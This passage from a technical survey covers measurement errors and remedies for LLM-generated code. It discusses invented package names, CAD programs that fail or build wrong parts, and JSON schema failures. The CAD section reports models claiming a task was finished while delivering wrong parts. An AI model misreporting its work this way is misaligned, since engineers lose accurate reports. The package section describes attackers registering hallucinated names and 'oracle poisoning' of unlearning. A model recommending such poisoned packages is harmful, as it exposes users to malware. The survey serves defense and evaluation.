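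In 2024, by contrast, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, and *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. These findings are compatible with Churilov's, because a small group of shared names can account for a large part of the mentions even if most invented names are rare and specific to one model.

### How often strangers register the names

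Within roughly six months, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 invented names. One package carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty. One of these was a reservation by its publisher, and the other contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders, as well as attackers, register such names.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally left in a public repository from 30 April 2026 until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing the names attracts registrations. One of the 104 published names was registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). In the main comparison, which matched published names with similar unpublished ones, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names were registered. This is weak evidence that publication does no harm, because the experiment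 could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the experiment began, even though the registries had removed the malware.

### How the measurements go wrong

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% per mention, about a quarter higher than the corrected ones. The corrections for Claude Haiku 4.5, which removed 296 of its 1,394 supposed inventions, show where the errors came from:

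| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
| Status unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

Import names were the largest problem. A program that uses Pillow, a Python image library, correctly contains the line `import PIL`, but a script that looks for a package called PIL instead of Pillow can report PIL as invented. This error is especially misleading in comparisons between models, because every competent model writes the same correct line. Of the PyPI names on the earlier list of shared inventions, 26 were import names of this kind.

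Churilov's correction uses a table of about 1,157 common import names and still counts rarer names as invented. The table covers only Python, so some of the remaining gap between Python and JavaScript may be an artefact of the correction.

The earlier versions counted 51 mentions of existing packages as inventions because they compared replies from April 2026 with lists from 2025, which lacked any package that appeared in between. Checking a live registry months later can cause the opposite error, since a name that was unregistered in April may be registered by November. The fourth version avoids both errors by comparing creation dates.

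Python's standard library modules, such as `math`, come with the language and appear in no registry, so a check against a registry can also count them as invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) calculated hallucination rates for eight small open models with and without these modules on the list of valid names. Leaving the modules off raised the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points, from 19.0% to 28.4%. Churilov found no such names among the candidates, so this error does not affect every study.

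In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied small models that run on a developer's own hardware. They gave 300 Python prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and passed the failures to Llama 3.3 70B. Their detector flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%). About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or poor imitations of well-known projects.

That description is doubtful for most of them. Of the 90 flags on existing names, 36 were for PIL and 18 were for five other import names of well-known projects. If the models wrote these names in import statements, the code was correct. The detector flagged them because the packages registered under those exact names were missing too many details, such as a link to a code repository. Raj and Sahu did not check every package by hand. Counting only the names that do not exist would lower the rate from 21.7% to about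 11%. Even that figure is not typical of everyday work, because 105 of the 300 prompts were written to make the models invent names.

Revisions to the script also show how much the handling of names matters. The first version picked up ordinary English words and abbreviations from the replies, and the first model ran out of attempts on 79% of prompts. Rewriting the script reduced this to 57%, and the next version, which added a table of import names, reduced it to 30%. On the full set of 300 prompts, it was 28.7%. The prompt sets overlapped but were not identical, so the size of each drop is approximate.

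### Looking names up

The simplest remedy is to look up each package name in the registry before installing anything. The check is quick, and a missing name is a definite error. But the lookup succeeds once an attacker has registered the name, so Spracklen and colleagues reject this kind of filter. They consider it more effective to use a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity for example, though such a list is crude and laborious to maintain.

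A lookup would still have caught about 99% of the invented names in Churilov's experiment, because they remained unregistered after six months. A list of packages from before the model's release would also block names that attackers registered later, but it would reject genuine new packages too.

Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, a program that checks package names during decoding. When it detects an install command in the reply, it restricts how the model can write the package name, blocking every token that could not lead to one of the 706,618 names on a PyPI list. After "num", for example, it allows "py" because "numpy" is on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

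Four remedies have results for the same two older models, as shares of package names that do not exist:

| Remedy | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| The model checks its own names | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Relevant real packages added to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Further training on valid answers | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Registry list enforced during decoding | 0% | 0% |

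The method guarantees the zeros for any model, but only in install commands, so an import statement can still contain an invented name. When the method blocks a name, the model may instead write the name of a real package that does the wrong job, which is the same problem as a transition to the wrong existing state. The list must also be free of attackers' packages. The method added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per reply, and Liu and colleagues found no loss of coding ability. Further training, by contrast, lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

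The effect of adding real packages to the prompt varies by language. In an experiment by Djire and colleagues, it lowered the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1% across eight models and four languages. The rate fell by an average of 24.9 percentage points in Rust but rose by 12.7 in JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. They suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused the increase. Engineers who adopt this remedy should measure its effect in the language they use.

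When prompts already contained made-up package names, the rate of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 80.9% to 95.2%. A wrong name in a ticket or an old document could presumably have the same effect.

### Unlearning, and its weakness

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove the inventions from the model itself. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

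1. The model answers coding prompts and lists the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up every name in a copy of the PyPI list.
3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and holds the rest of the text close to the original model's output.
4. When a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

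The rate fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. Average scores on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6% for the smaller model and fell from 77.4% to 73.2% for the larger one.

These results are promising, but the test was small. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 tasks used in training, so the experiment shows that the effect holds when the wording changes but provides little evidence about new tasks. The starting rates are so high because the researchers chose tasks that had produced many invented packages.

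The method's main weakness is that it depends on the registry. If an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the program classifies it as valid, and the training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it. They advise using a copy of the registry audited for such names. Churilov's figure of about 1% suggests that few names would cause this problem today, but an attacker who knew that a company used the method would have a reason to register more.

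### Invented functions in real libraries

A model can also name a real package but call a function that the package does not contain, or pass a parameter that one of its functions does not accept. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) groups these errors with invented packages, because in each case the code contradicts facts about existing libraries. It excludes syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. The unknown methods that the Java compiler rejected in model-written mutants are similar errors.

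The 2026 evidence covers the kinds of error better than their frequency. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing code in several languages, divides the failures into invented packages, invented functions and wrong arguments to real functions. Wrong arguments made up less than 10% of these failures in most languages, but 21% to 33% in Julia. Giving the models more of the surrounding code changed the mix, and in Go failures shifted from invented packages to invented functions. These percentages are shares of failures, so they do not measure what share of all calls are invented.

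Changes to a library are one source of such errors. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gave models documentation for recent changes and asked for code that used them. When the prompt contained an unfamiliar function name, the models often replaced it with an invented one. In one case, a model chose the right function but the program failed because the model set the `rule` parameter to "genz-malek", which the function does not accept. The accepted value is apparently "genz-malik".

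Asking a second model to look for such errors is unreliable. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compared a model judge with a program that checks names by fixed rules, using code that two models had updated for new library versions. For the code from Codestral, half of the judge's warnings were about valid calls, and the judge missed eight inventions. The rule-based program raised no false alarms, but it missed some wrong argument types and some invented names that happened to match real ones.

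Functions are easier to check than packages in one respect, because once the right version of a library is installed, its functions form a fixed list that no stranger can add to. A type checker or a test run can find many calls to nonexistent functions before the code goes into use. The package itself must still be genuine, so the registry check should come before installation.

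## CAD programs that fail to run or to build a solid

A CAD program usually stops at once if it calls a function that does not exist. It can also fail when every function exists, because its numbers may describe a geometrically impossible solid. A program that runs to the end can still produce a part that is impossible to manufacture, or a sound part that does not match the request.

### From program to part

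Language models often write CAD programs in CadQuery, a Python library. The program lists operations, such as making a box or subtracting a cylinder, and a geometry kernel called OpenCASCADE computes the result as a set of faces that should enclose a volume. The following invented program makes a plate of 80 by 50 by 10 millimetres with a round hole through the middle:

```python
import cadquery as cq
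plate = cq.Workplane("XY").box(80, 50, 10)
drill = cq.Workplane("XY").cylinder(30, 7.5)
part = plate.cut(drill)
```

CadQuery centres both shapes on the same point. The plate extends 5 mm above and below that point and the cylinder extends 15 mm, so the cut goes right through. Small mistakes in such a program can lead to three different failures:

1. Crash: the program also rounds the plate's vertical edges, with a radius of 30 mm. Two rounded corners would need 60 mm, but the plate is only 50 mm wide. The kernel reports an error and returns no part.
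2. Invalid solid: the program draws a four-sided outline and extends it upwards into a block, but lists two corners in the wrong order. The outline now crosses itself like a bow tie. Every line runs, but two walls of the block pass through each other and the walls on one side of the crossing are inside out. A validity check should reject the block.
3. Wrong shape: the cylinder is 6 mm tall instead of 30. It lies entirely inside the plate, so the cut leaves a sealed cavity and no hole. The solid is valid.

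*ExpConCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a model that was asked for two openings in a block cut both inside the block, leaving a sealed cavity.

Few studies count invalid solids separately from crashes. In *FllumaOne*, Zhan (2026) trained a small model on 80,000 CAD programs and tested it on 10,000 descriptions. Of the resulting programs, 99.98% were valid Python, 99.97% built a shape and 99.14% passed the checks on the solid and its exported file. Of the 86 failures, 83 occurred after a shape had been built, so a test that only ran the code would have missed nearly all of them. Failures were unusually rare because the test and training programs came from the same templates.

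General models often produce wrong shapes. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write CAD programs for 13 precisely specified parts, and measured the results with the CAD kernel. Of 468 attempts, 151 failed: 95 produced no valid solid, and 56 produced a valid solid with a wrong dimension, hole position or other property. When the models wrote one program without feedback, they reported that they had finished in 98% of attempts, and 14.1% of attempts ended in a valid but wrong part that the model had reported as finished. This share fell to 3.2% when the models had to see the kernel's measurements of their final version before reporting that they had finished.

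Some of these errors depend on how one reads the request. Of the 31 wrong parts that came with a claim of success over the whole experiment, 13 were versions of one L-shaped bracket, whose description can mean a base 40 mm or 48 mm deep.

The gap between programs that run and programs that produce the right shape is wider on BenchCAD, a benchmark for reconstructing industrial parts. According to *CADENA* (2026), up to 96.5% of programs ran for the general models whose outputs the benchmark's makers regraded, but the models' shape overlap stayed below 0.36. Overlap is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover, so identical shapes score 1. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an overlap of 0.706.

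A high overlap does not guarantee a usable part either. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a quadcopter frame that had small gaps between its arms and the hub, even though its overlap was 0.985 and it passed both the kernel's checks and an inspection by a second model.

Published invalid rates combine these failures in different ways. *CADBench* (2026) counts syntax errors, failed operations and unusable solids in one rate. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) reports five checks in order: parsing, running, building a solid, passing the kernel's validation and exporting a file. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation* (2026) uses the kernel's validity check but tolerates partial failures of advanced features, on the grounds that OpenCASCADE is less robust than commercial kernels. A program that rounds only one of the four edges it should round could therefore count as valid.

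### Invalid rates by difficulty

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed rates by model in *Text2CAD-Bench*, released in May. They wrote 600 descriptions of parts at four levels and asked models for CadQuery programs. An attempt failed if the program crashed, ran for more than 60 seconds, or produced empty or degenerate geometry. After a crash, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times. An output counted as invalid only if every attempt failed.

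| Model | Simple shapes (L1) | Combined features (L2) | Sweeps, lofts and shells (L3) | Real-world objects (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 68.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.3% | 22.3% | 69.0% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 13.7% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 43.7% | 70.0% | 54% |
| Qwen3-max | 21.4% | 33.4% | 92.0% | 62% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 24.8% | 33.4% | 91.0% | 81% |

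The first three columns are for prompts that describe the shape's appearance. Prompts that list the construction steps gave higher invalid rates on L1 and L2 for all six models. The L3 column covers operations such as the sweep, which drags a flat profile along a curved path. Most L3 programs still failed after four attempts.

The table leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, whose published results look partly miscopied. Its L2 and L3 rates are both 12.8%, although every other model's L3 rate is a whole number. Its L2 shape scores are also identical to those of GLM 4.7. Gemini 3 Flash's L4 rate of 17% was by far the lowest.

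A model can have a low invalid rate even when its parts are badly wrong. Text2CAD, an older model trained specifically for CAD, had an invalid rate of 2% on the L3 descriptions, but its parts had an average overlap of only 0.04 with the correct ones.

Failures were far rarer in *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, September 2026), which tested two systems on 1,000 descriptions. Both used GPT-5.5. The baseline, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ran at its highest reasoning setting with four worked examples and at most three attempts. It failed to produce a valid part for 15 of the descriptions. The ReliCAD system, which first writes a specification and a building plan and could repair its first version up to three times, failed for 2.

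ReliCAD's extra attempt may explain part of this difference, but extra attempts alone do not ensure valid parts. When Zheng and colleagues replaced ReliCAD's detailed checks with an inspection of rendered images, validity fell to 92.3%, below the baseline.

Both systems used a newer model, GPT-5.5, but they also had a simplified set of CAD commands, a different kernel and different parts to build. The drop in the invalid rate from 68% to 1.5% therefore cannot be attributed to the model alone.

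### What retries do to the rate

If each attempt fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is fⁿ. For a model that fails on 20% of attempts, a study that allowed one attempt per part would then report a 20% failure rate, while a study that allowed three attempts on the same parts would report 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Real attempts are not independent, because some parts are harder than others. Suppose 10% of the parts fail every time and each of the others has a 1 in 9 chance of failing on each attempt. The failure rate for a single attempt is 20%, since 10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20%. After three attempts, 10.1% of the parts have failed every time, because almost all the easier parts have succeeded and none of the hard ones has. In general, if part i fails with probability fᵢ, the failure rate after n attempts is the average of fᵢⁿ over all parts,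 which is never lower than the single-attempt rate raised to the power n.

The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that something like this happened in Text2CAD-Bench. For simple shapes, 11.1% of its outputs were still invalid after four attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 58% of single attempts would have had to fail to produce that rate. It is more likely that most of the simple shapes worked early and a few descriptions failed every time.

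A retry is also not independent of the earlier attempt when the model sees the error message, as in the SysML v2 repair loop. Barkley and colleagues raised the share of programs that ran from 95% to 100% with a system that looks up documentation for the error and allows three corrections. Their single-attempt baseline had neither the documentation nor a plan, so retrying does not account for all of the five-point gain.

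Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CADForge*, found that certain CadQuery operations failed repeatedly. They had a language model study runs with these failures and write ten helper functions for the fragile operations. The helper for a rounded box limits the radius to 45% of the shortest side and, if the rounding still fails, returns the box with sharp edges. This fallback avoids the crash but produces the wrong shape, because the part lacks the rounding specified in the program.

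### Counting every execution

CADForge, published in October 2026, reconstructs objects such as furniture from a single image. Lu and colleagues wanted a shape from every system for every object, so they queried the ordinary models repeatedly until a program ran. A final invalid rate would therefore have been zero for all of these models. To show the failures along the way, they calculated

validity rate = successful executions ÷ all executions.

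If two systems each deliver 100 parts, but one needs 105 executions and the other 300, their validity rates are 95% and 33%.

| System | What counts as one execution | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAD-Coder | A whole program | 94.59% |
| CADForge | One component | 93.81% |
| Procedura | One component | 86.84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A whole program | 85.97% |
| GPT-5.5 | A whole program | 83.49% |
| MiniMax-M3 | A whole program | 80.40% |
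| Kimi K3 | A whole program | 78.90% |
| Articraft | One compilation | 62.15% |

GPT-5.5 needed about 120 executions for every 100 programs that worked. This ratio is much more informative than a final failure rate of zero, especially for an engineer who pays for each attempt.

The middle column matters when comparing systems because CADForge builds an object component by component, and a table leg is easier than a whole table. If each of an object's five components had an independent 93.81% chance of working the first time, all five would do so only 73% of the time. CADForge's rate therefore does not prove that it builds whole objects more smoothly than GPT-5.5, the model it uses. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find a definition of an attempt that fits every workflow.

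CAD-Coder, a model trained for CAD, had the highest validity rate and the least accurate shapes in the table.

### How missing parts flatter a model

A program that fails to build a solid produces no shape to compare with the target, so most studies average shape scores over valid outputs only. Suppose two models attempt 100 parts, 60 easy and 40 hard, and model B builds none of the hard ones. Its average shape score then covers only easy parts.

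| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid parts | 100 | 60 |
| Average overlap on easy parts | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap on hard parts | 0.50 | – |
| Average over valid parts | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Average with 0 for each failure | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Model A scores higher on the easy parts and is the only one to build the hard parts, yet model B has the higher average over valid parts. This is because model B's average leaves out the hard parts it failed to build, on which it would have scored badly.

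When Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for a list of CAD commands instead of a CadQuery program, its invalid rate on simple shapes rose from 13.3% to 67.3%. Its average overlap, which counted only valid outputs, also rose, from 0.54 to 0.71. They warn that the valid outputs were for the easiest parts. If each failure had counted as zero, the average would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.23.

The same bias may affect another of the paper's findings. MiniMax M2.1 had the best scores for several kinds of detail on the real-world objects, which the paper takes as a sign that writing programs that run reliably and designing well are largely separate abilities. But those scores cover only the 19% of objects for which MiniMax produced a valid part, and these may well have been the easy ones.

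### Giving a failed part a score

The simplest remedy is to score each failure as zero. Zheng and colleagues did this in their significance test but not in their published averages. Including the zeros would lower the average overlap from 0.875 to 0.874 for ReliCAD and from 0.858 to 0.845 for Codex.

Scoring a missing part as zero does not work for Chamfer distance, another common measure, which averages the distances from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other. A perfect part scores zero, and the distance has no upper limit that could serve as the score for a missing one. *CADReasoner* (2026) reports the median distance instead of the mean to reduce the bias from invalid outputs. A median is less sensitive to extreme values, but a median over only the valid parts still leaves out the missing ones.

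In August 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed giving each failed sample a poor score taken from the valid ones. They sort the valid results and use the value that cuts off the worst tenth. They tested this on 200 deliberately vague descriptions, such as a plate with two holes and no dimensions. GPT-5 rated the match between each part and its description from 0 to 10. The results for two simple prompts, one plain and one asking for step-by-step reasoning, show the effect:

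| Model and prompt | Invalid | Valid parts only | Failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, plain | 50.5% | 4.68 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, step by step | 67.0% | 5.18 | 3.05 |
| GPT-5, plain | 38.5% | 5.89 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 32.0% | 5.48 | 4.05 |

With Qwen3.5-27B, step-by-step reasoning scores higher than the plain prompt when failed parts are excluded, but lower when they are included. This reversal holds for any single score below about 3.7 assigned to every failed part.

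Liu and colleagues chose the worst tenth to keep a few extreme results from dominating the average. The choice is still arbitrary, because the worst twentieth would be just as defensible. Under the present rule, a program that fails to build a part also scores better than some programs that build one.

The penalty also appears to differ from one method to another. If a share v of the parts is valid, the score p given to each failure follows from

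p = (score with failures − v × score of valid parts) ÷ (1 − v).

For Qwen3.5-27B with step-by-step reasoning, this is (3.05 − 0.33 × 5.18) ÷ 0.67, or 2.0 points. For GPT-5 it is 1.2 points with the plain prompt and 1.0 with step-by-step reasoning. The published distances show the same pattern, with a penalty per failure of about 109 units for one older CAD model and 255 for another. The worst tenth evidently comes from each method's own valid parts, so a method with poor valid parts gets a larger penalty for each failure.

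When two methods have close scores, penalising their failures differently can change which one ranks higher. For GPT-5, the plain prompt leads the step-by-step prompt by 4.09 to 4.05, but if a failure scored 1.0 under both prompts, the step-by-step prompt would lead by 4.05 to 4.01. A single penalty for all methods, fixed before the experiment, would remove this problem.

*MIRAGE-CAD* compares two systems' shapes only on parts for which both have a score, and separately reports how many parts each system could be scored on, so the comparison needs no penalty. In the invented example, model A would then win by 0.90 to 0.85 on the 60 shared parts, and the report would also show that it built 100 parts and the other model 60.

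## JSON output and decoders that enforce a schema

A CAD kernel runs a program, but many engineering tools load data, such as a list of mutants or a set of arrows between variables. Engineers usually ask the model to write this data as JSON. JSON is plain text, so a language model can produce it, and almost every programming language has a parser for it. Its named fields and nested lists can hold most of the structures a tool needs, and a short converter can rebuild them in the tool's own format, as in the Stateflow experiment.

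A converter for the door controller could receive several kinds of faulty reply:

- Text around the data: the reply begins "Here are the five versions:", and a strict parser stops at the first letter.
- Broken nesting: a bracket is missing or closes the wrong level.
- Missing field: an item names transition 7 but leaves out its new target.
- Wrong type: the target is the word "two", but the converter expects the number 2.

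Text around the data and broken nesting stop the parser, while a missing field or a wrong type breaks only the schema.

### Schemas enforced only by the prompt

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, measured how often nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic made such errors when only the prompt told them to follow the schema. To answer each general-knowledge or financial question, a model listed the entities involved and gave each an identifier, then collected facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of the three steps had its own schema. Pydantic, a Python library that validates data against a schema, checked every reply, and the model could retry a rejected reply up to three times.

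Pydantic rejected 1,126 of 3,997 replies (28.2%), but 878 of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5. The other eight models had a combined rejection rate of 9.3%.

| Model | Replies rejected | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copy of the schema instead of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
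| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form |

These rates include retries. On the first attempt, Pydantic accepted 75.7% of replies, or 90.5% excluding Claude Haiku 4.5. That model put all 475 of its first attempts inside Markdown code fences, which are lines of three backticks that mark the start and end of a code block.

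Fences accounted for 681 of the failures, overlong texts for 263 and badly formed identifiers for 126. For example, a GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for a street address, although the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter. Verma recorded only one case of malformed JSON, one missing field (hidden inside a fence) and no wrong types. Pydantic ran in a mode that converts a string such as "3" to a number where the schema expects one, so a stricter program might have found some wrong types.

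Only 327 of the 681 fenced replies were valid after a script removed the fence. Most of the others contained a text that was too long, an error missing from the original message because the parser had stopped at the fence. Removing the fences would have lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate of invalid replies from 21.4% to 9.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only to 44.2%.

The schema's limits also affect the rejection rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same replies against higher limits, the share rejected fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

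Some of the checks resembled the count and reference checks on an engineering artefact. The model had to state how many entities and facts it listed, and those counts had to match the lists. The main entity it named also had to be in the list. Every reply that reached these checks passed. This is encouraging, although the model chose the counts itself and replies rejected earlier did not undergo these checks.

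### Code blocks that close too early

Removing a code fence is easy when the reply is a single JSON document, but harder when it is a Markdown document that contains code blocks. If a model puts a whole tutorial in one code block and the tutorial includes a Python example, the line of backticks that ends the example also ends the outer block. A script that extracts the outer block then gets only the first part of the tutorial.

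*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, September 2026) used 4,179 prompts to test whether nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the boundaries of code blocks correctly. In the main experiment, 38.0% of replies had the right content but broken block boundaries. Everyday rates are probably lower, because a third of these prompts told the model to put its whole reply in a code block and half asked it to show raw Markdown source. When the prompt did not mention an outer block, the models still added one to 37% of replies, and 40% to 55% of replies had a boundary error, depending on the content requested.

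The problem arises because the same mark opens and closes a block. The outer block needs a longer fence than any block inside it, but the models often failed to provide one even when told to. Telling them to use four backticks instead of three raised the share of correct boundaries from 10.3% to 32.4%. Lee and Kang found that JSON, which uses different brackets for opening and closing, did not have this problem.

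### Blocking tokens, step by step

For constrained decoding, software first translates the schema into a grammar. For each new token, the decoder then does the following:

1. It keeps track of the current position in the grammar. After `"target":` in a reply about the door controller, the schema allows only a number from 1 to 5.
2. It finds the tokens that can come next. "3" is allowed, but "9", "12" and "door" are not.
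3. It blocks all the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token and moves to the next position. After "3", for example, another digit is no longer allowed.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rescaling as

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows token s, and 0 otherwise,

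where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens.

Suppose the model gives 70% to "9", which is not an existing state, 20% to "3" and 10% to "2". Blocking "9" leaves a total probability of Z = 0.3, so "3" now has 0.2 / 0.3 = 67% and "2" has 33%. The reference now always points to an existing state, but it may still be the wrong one. If the correct target is 2, blocking raises the chance of a correct reference from 10% to 33%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong reference to an existing state from 20% to 67%. Without blocking, a check against the list of states would have caught the 9. A low Z is therefore a useful warning, and a decoder could record Z and mark these references for review.

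Names that span several tokens can cause a further distortion. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, point out that the decoder blocks only tokens that immediately break the grammar and ignores how probable the rest of the text is. Suppose the schema allows two names, "door_closed" and "latch_open". The model begins with "door" 80% of the time and "latch" 20%. After "door", the probability is 90% for "_open", which would form an invalid name, and 10% for "_closed". After "latch", the probability of "_open" is 90%.

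| Name | No blocking | Blocking token by token | Redrawing until the name is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| door_closed | 8% | 80% | 31% |
| latch_open | 18% | 20% | 69% |

Without blocking, the model writes "latch_open" more than twice as often as "door_closed". Blocking reverses this because both beginnings are allowed and only "_closed" can follow "door". Redrawing the whole name whenever it is invalid keeps the original preference. This is practical for a short identifier, but a long artefact might need a huge number of redraws.

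Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Consistent with this, blocking raises the probability of "latch_open" from 18% to 20% in the example. But they compare blocking with a single unconstrained attempt, and redrawing does much better here.

### Permitted references and exact counts

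JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON data, can list the permitted values of a field and set the minimum and maximum number of items in a list. If both limits are 25, a decoder that enforces the schema blocks the closing bracket until the list has 25 items and then blocks a 26th, so a complete reply has exactly 25. If the schema also lists the permitted values of a reference field, the model cannot invent a reference there.

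Some providers don't enforce these features. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI (August 2026), Google's Gemini interface (October 2026) and Anthropic (December 2026), and on Google Cloud's *Structured output*. It also includes dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software and compared its own product with three competitors in February 2026.

| Interface | List of permitted values | Minimum and maximum number of items | Distinct items |
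|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | No |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud | Yes, text values only | Yes, but high limits can cause an error | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, but capitalization may differ | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | No |
| dottxt | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's schema enforcement doesn't guarantee capitalization, so an output can still refer to a name that doesn't exist. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the permitted value is "Conversation topic 3", with no error. A tool that compares names exactly would then find no match. The change usually affects a letter after a space, so identifying states by number or by names without spaces should be safer.

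The interfaces also handle unsupported schema features differently. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error. Google Cloud ignores the feature and processes the request, so an engineer whose schema requires distinct items may wrongly assume that the decoder enforced this. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove unsupported limits from the schema and add them to the field's description, so the model is asked to follow them but the decoder does not enforce them. Some of these libraries then check the reply against the original limits.

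Anthropic's interface lacks limits on the number of items in a list, but an engineer can instead ask for an object with 25 required fields, named "version_1" to "version_25". This should guarantee the count, provided the schema is not too complex for the interface.

None of the five can require the items in a list to be distinct. If the schema requires 25 mutants and a model would otherwise end the list at 20, the decoder blocks the closing bracket until the model has written five more. Some of these will probably be duplicates, so a guaranteed count may raise the count ratio more than the yield. The engineer needs a separate program to remove duplicates and request replacements.

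A schema also cannot express most relations between fields. When a model writes a new state machine, the permitted targets depend on the states it has just declared, which were unknown when the schema was written. The engineer can first request the states, then build a second schema that lists them as the only permitted targets. A schema cannot enforce counts of larger structures either, which is why the causal-diagram tool could guarantee readable JSON and still return too few loops.

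Open references are harder to enforce because the list of valid names is long. OpenAI's limit of 1,000 values is too low for the hundreds of thousands of package names on PyPI. PackMonitor could enforce such a list only because it controlled the decoder directly.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in April to see how often the values in their JSON were correct. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return the answer as JSON. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of individual values that exactly match the correct ones. Replies that broke the schema scored zero.

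The best value accuracy was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score across all three. 99.3% of its replies followed the schema, but its value accuracy was 79.8% and only 46.9% of its replies were entirely correct. Invalid replies can account for at most 0.7 of the roughly 20 percentage points of value accuracy it lost.

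The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", and so does a correct value at the wrong position in a list. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the same models might do better in normal use. The researchers apparently work for the maker of Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth.

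*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on extracting data from emails, with five combinations of prompts and enforced formats. The methods that made smaller models' JSON valid also increased the number of wrong values. Part of this increase may be errors that already existed but could not be counted because the replies did not parse. The overlong texts inside Verma's code fences likewise became visible once the replies could be parsed.

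The software between the model and the engineer's program can also cause invalid outputs. In November 2026, *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues) compared six ways of connecting the same model to the same schemas, five through popular Python libraries and one through the provider's own. Almost all outputs were valid with three of the libraries (PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy), but the other three set-ups did much worse, bringing the overall share of valid outputs down to 68.4%. An engineer who gets many invalid outputs should therefore test the library before blaming the model. Many of the valid outputs still failed a check of their content, especially when the task was extracting data or answering questions about a policy.

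### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

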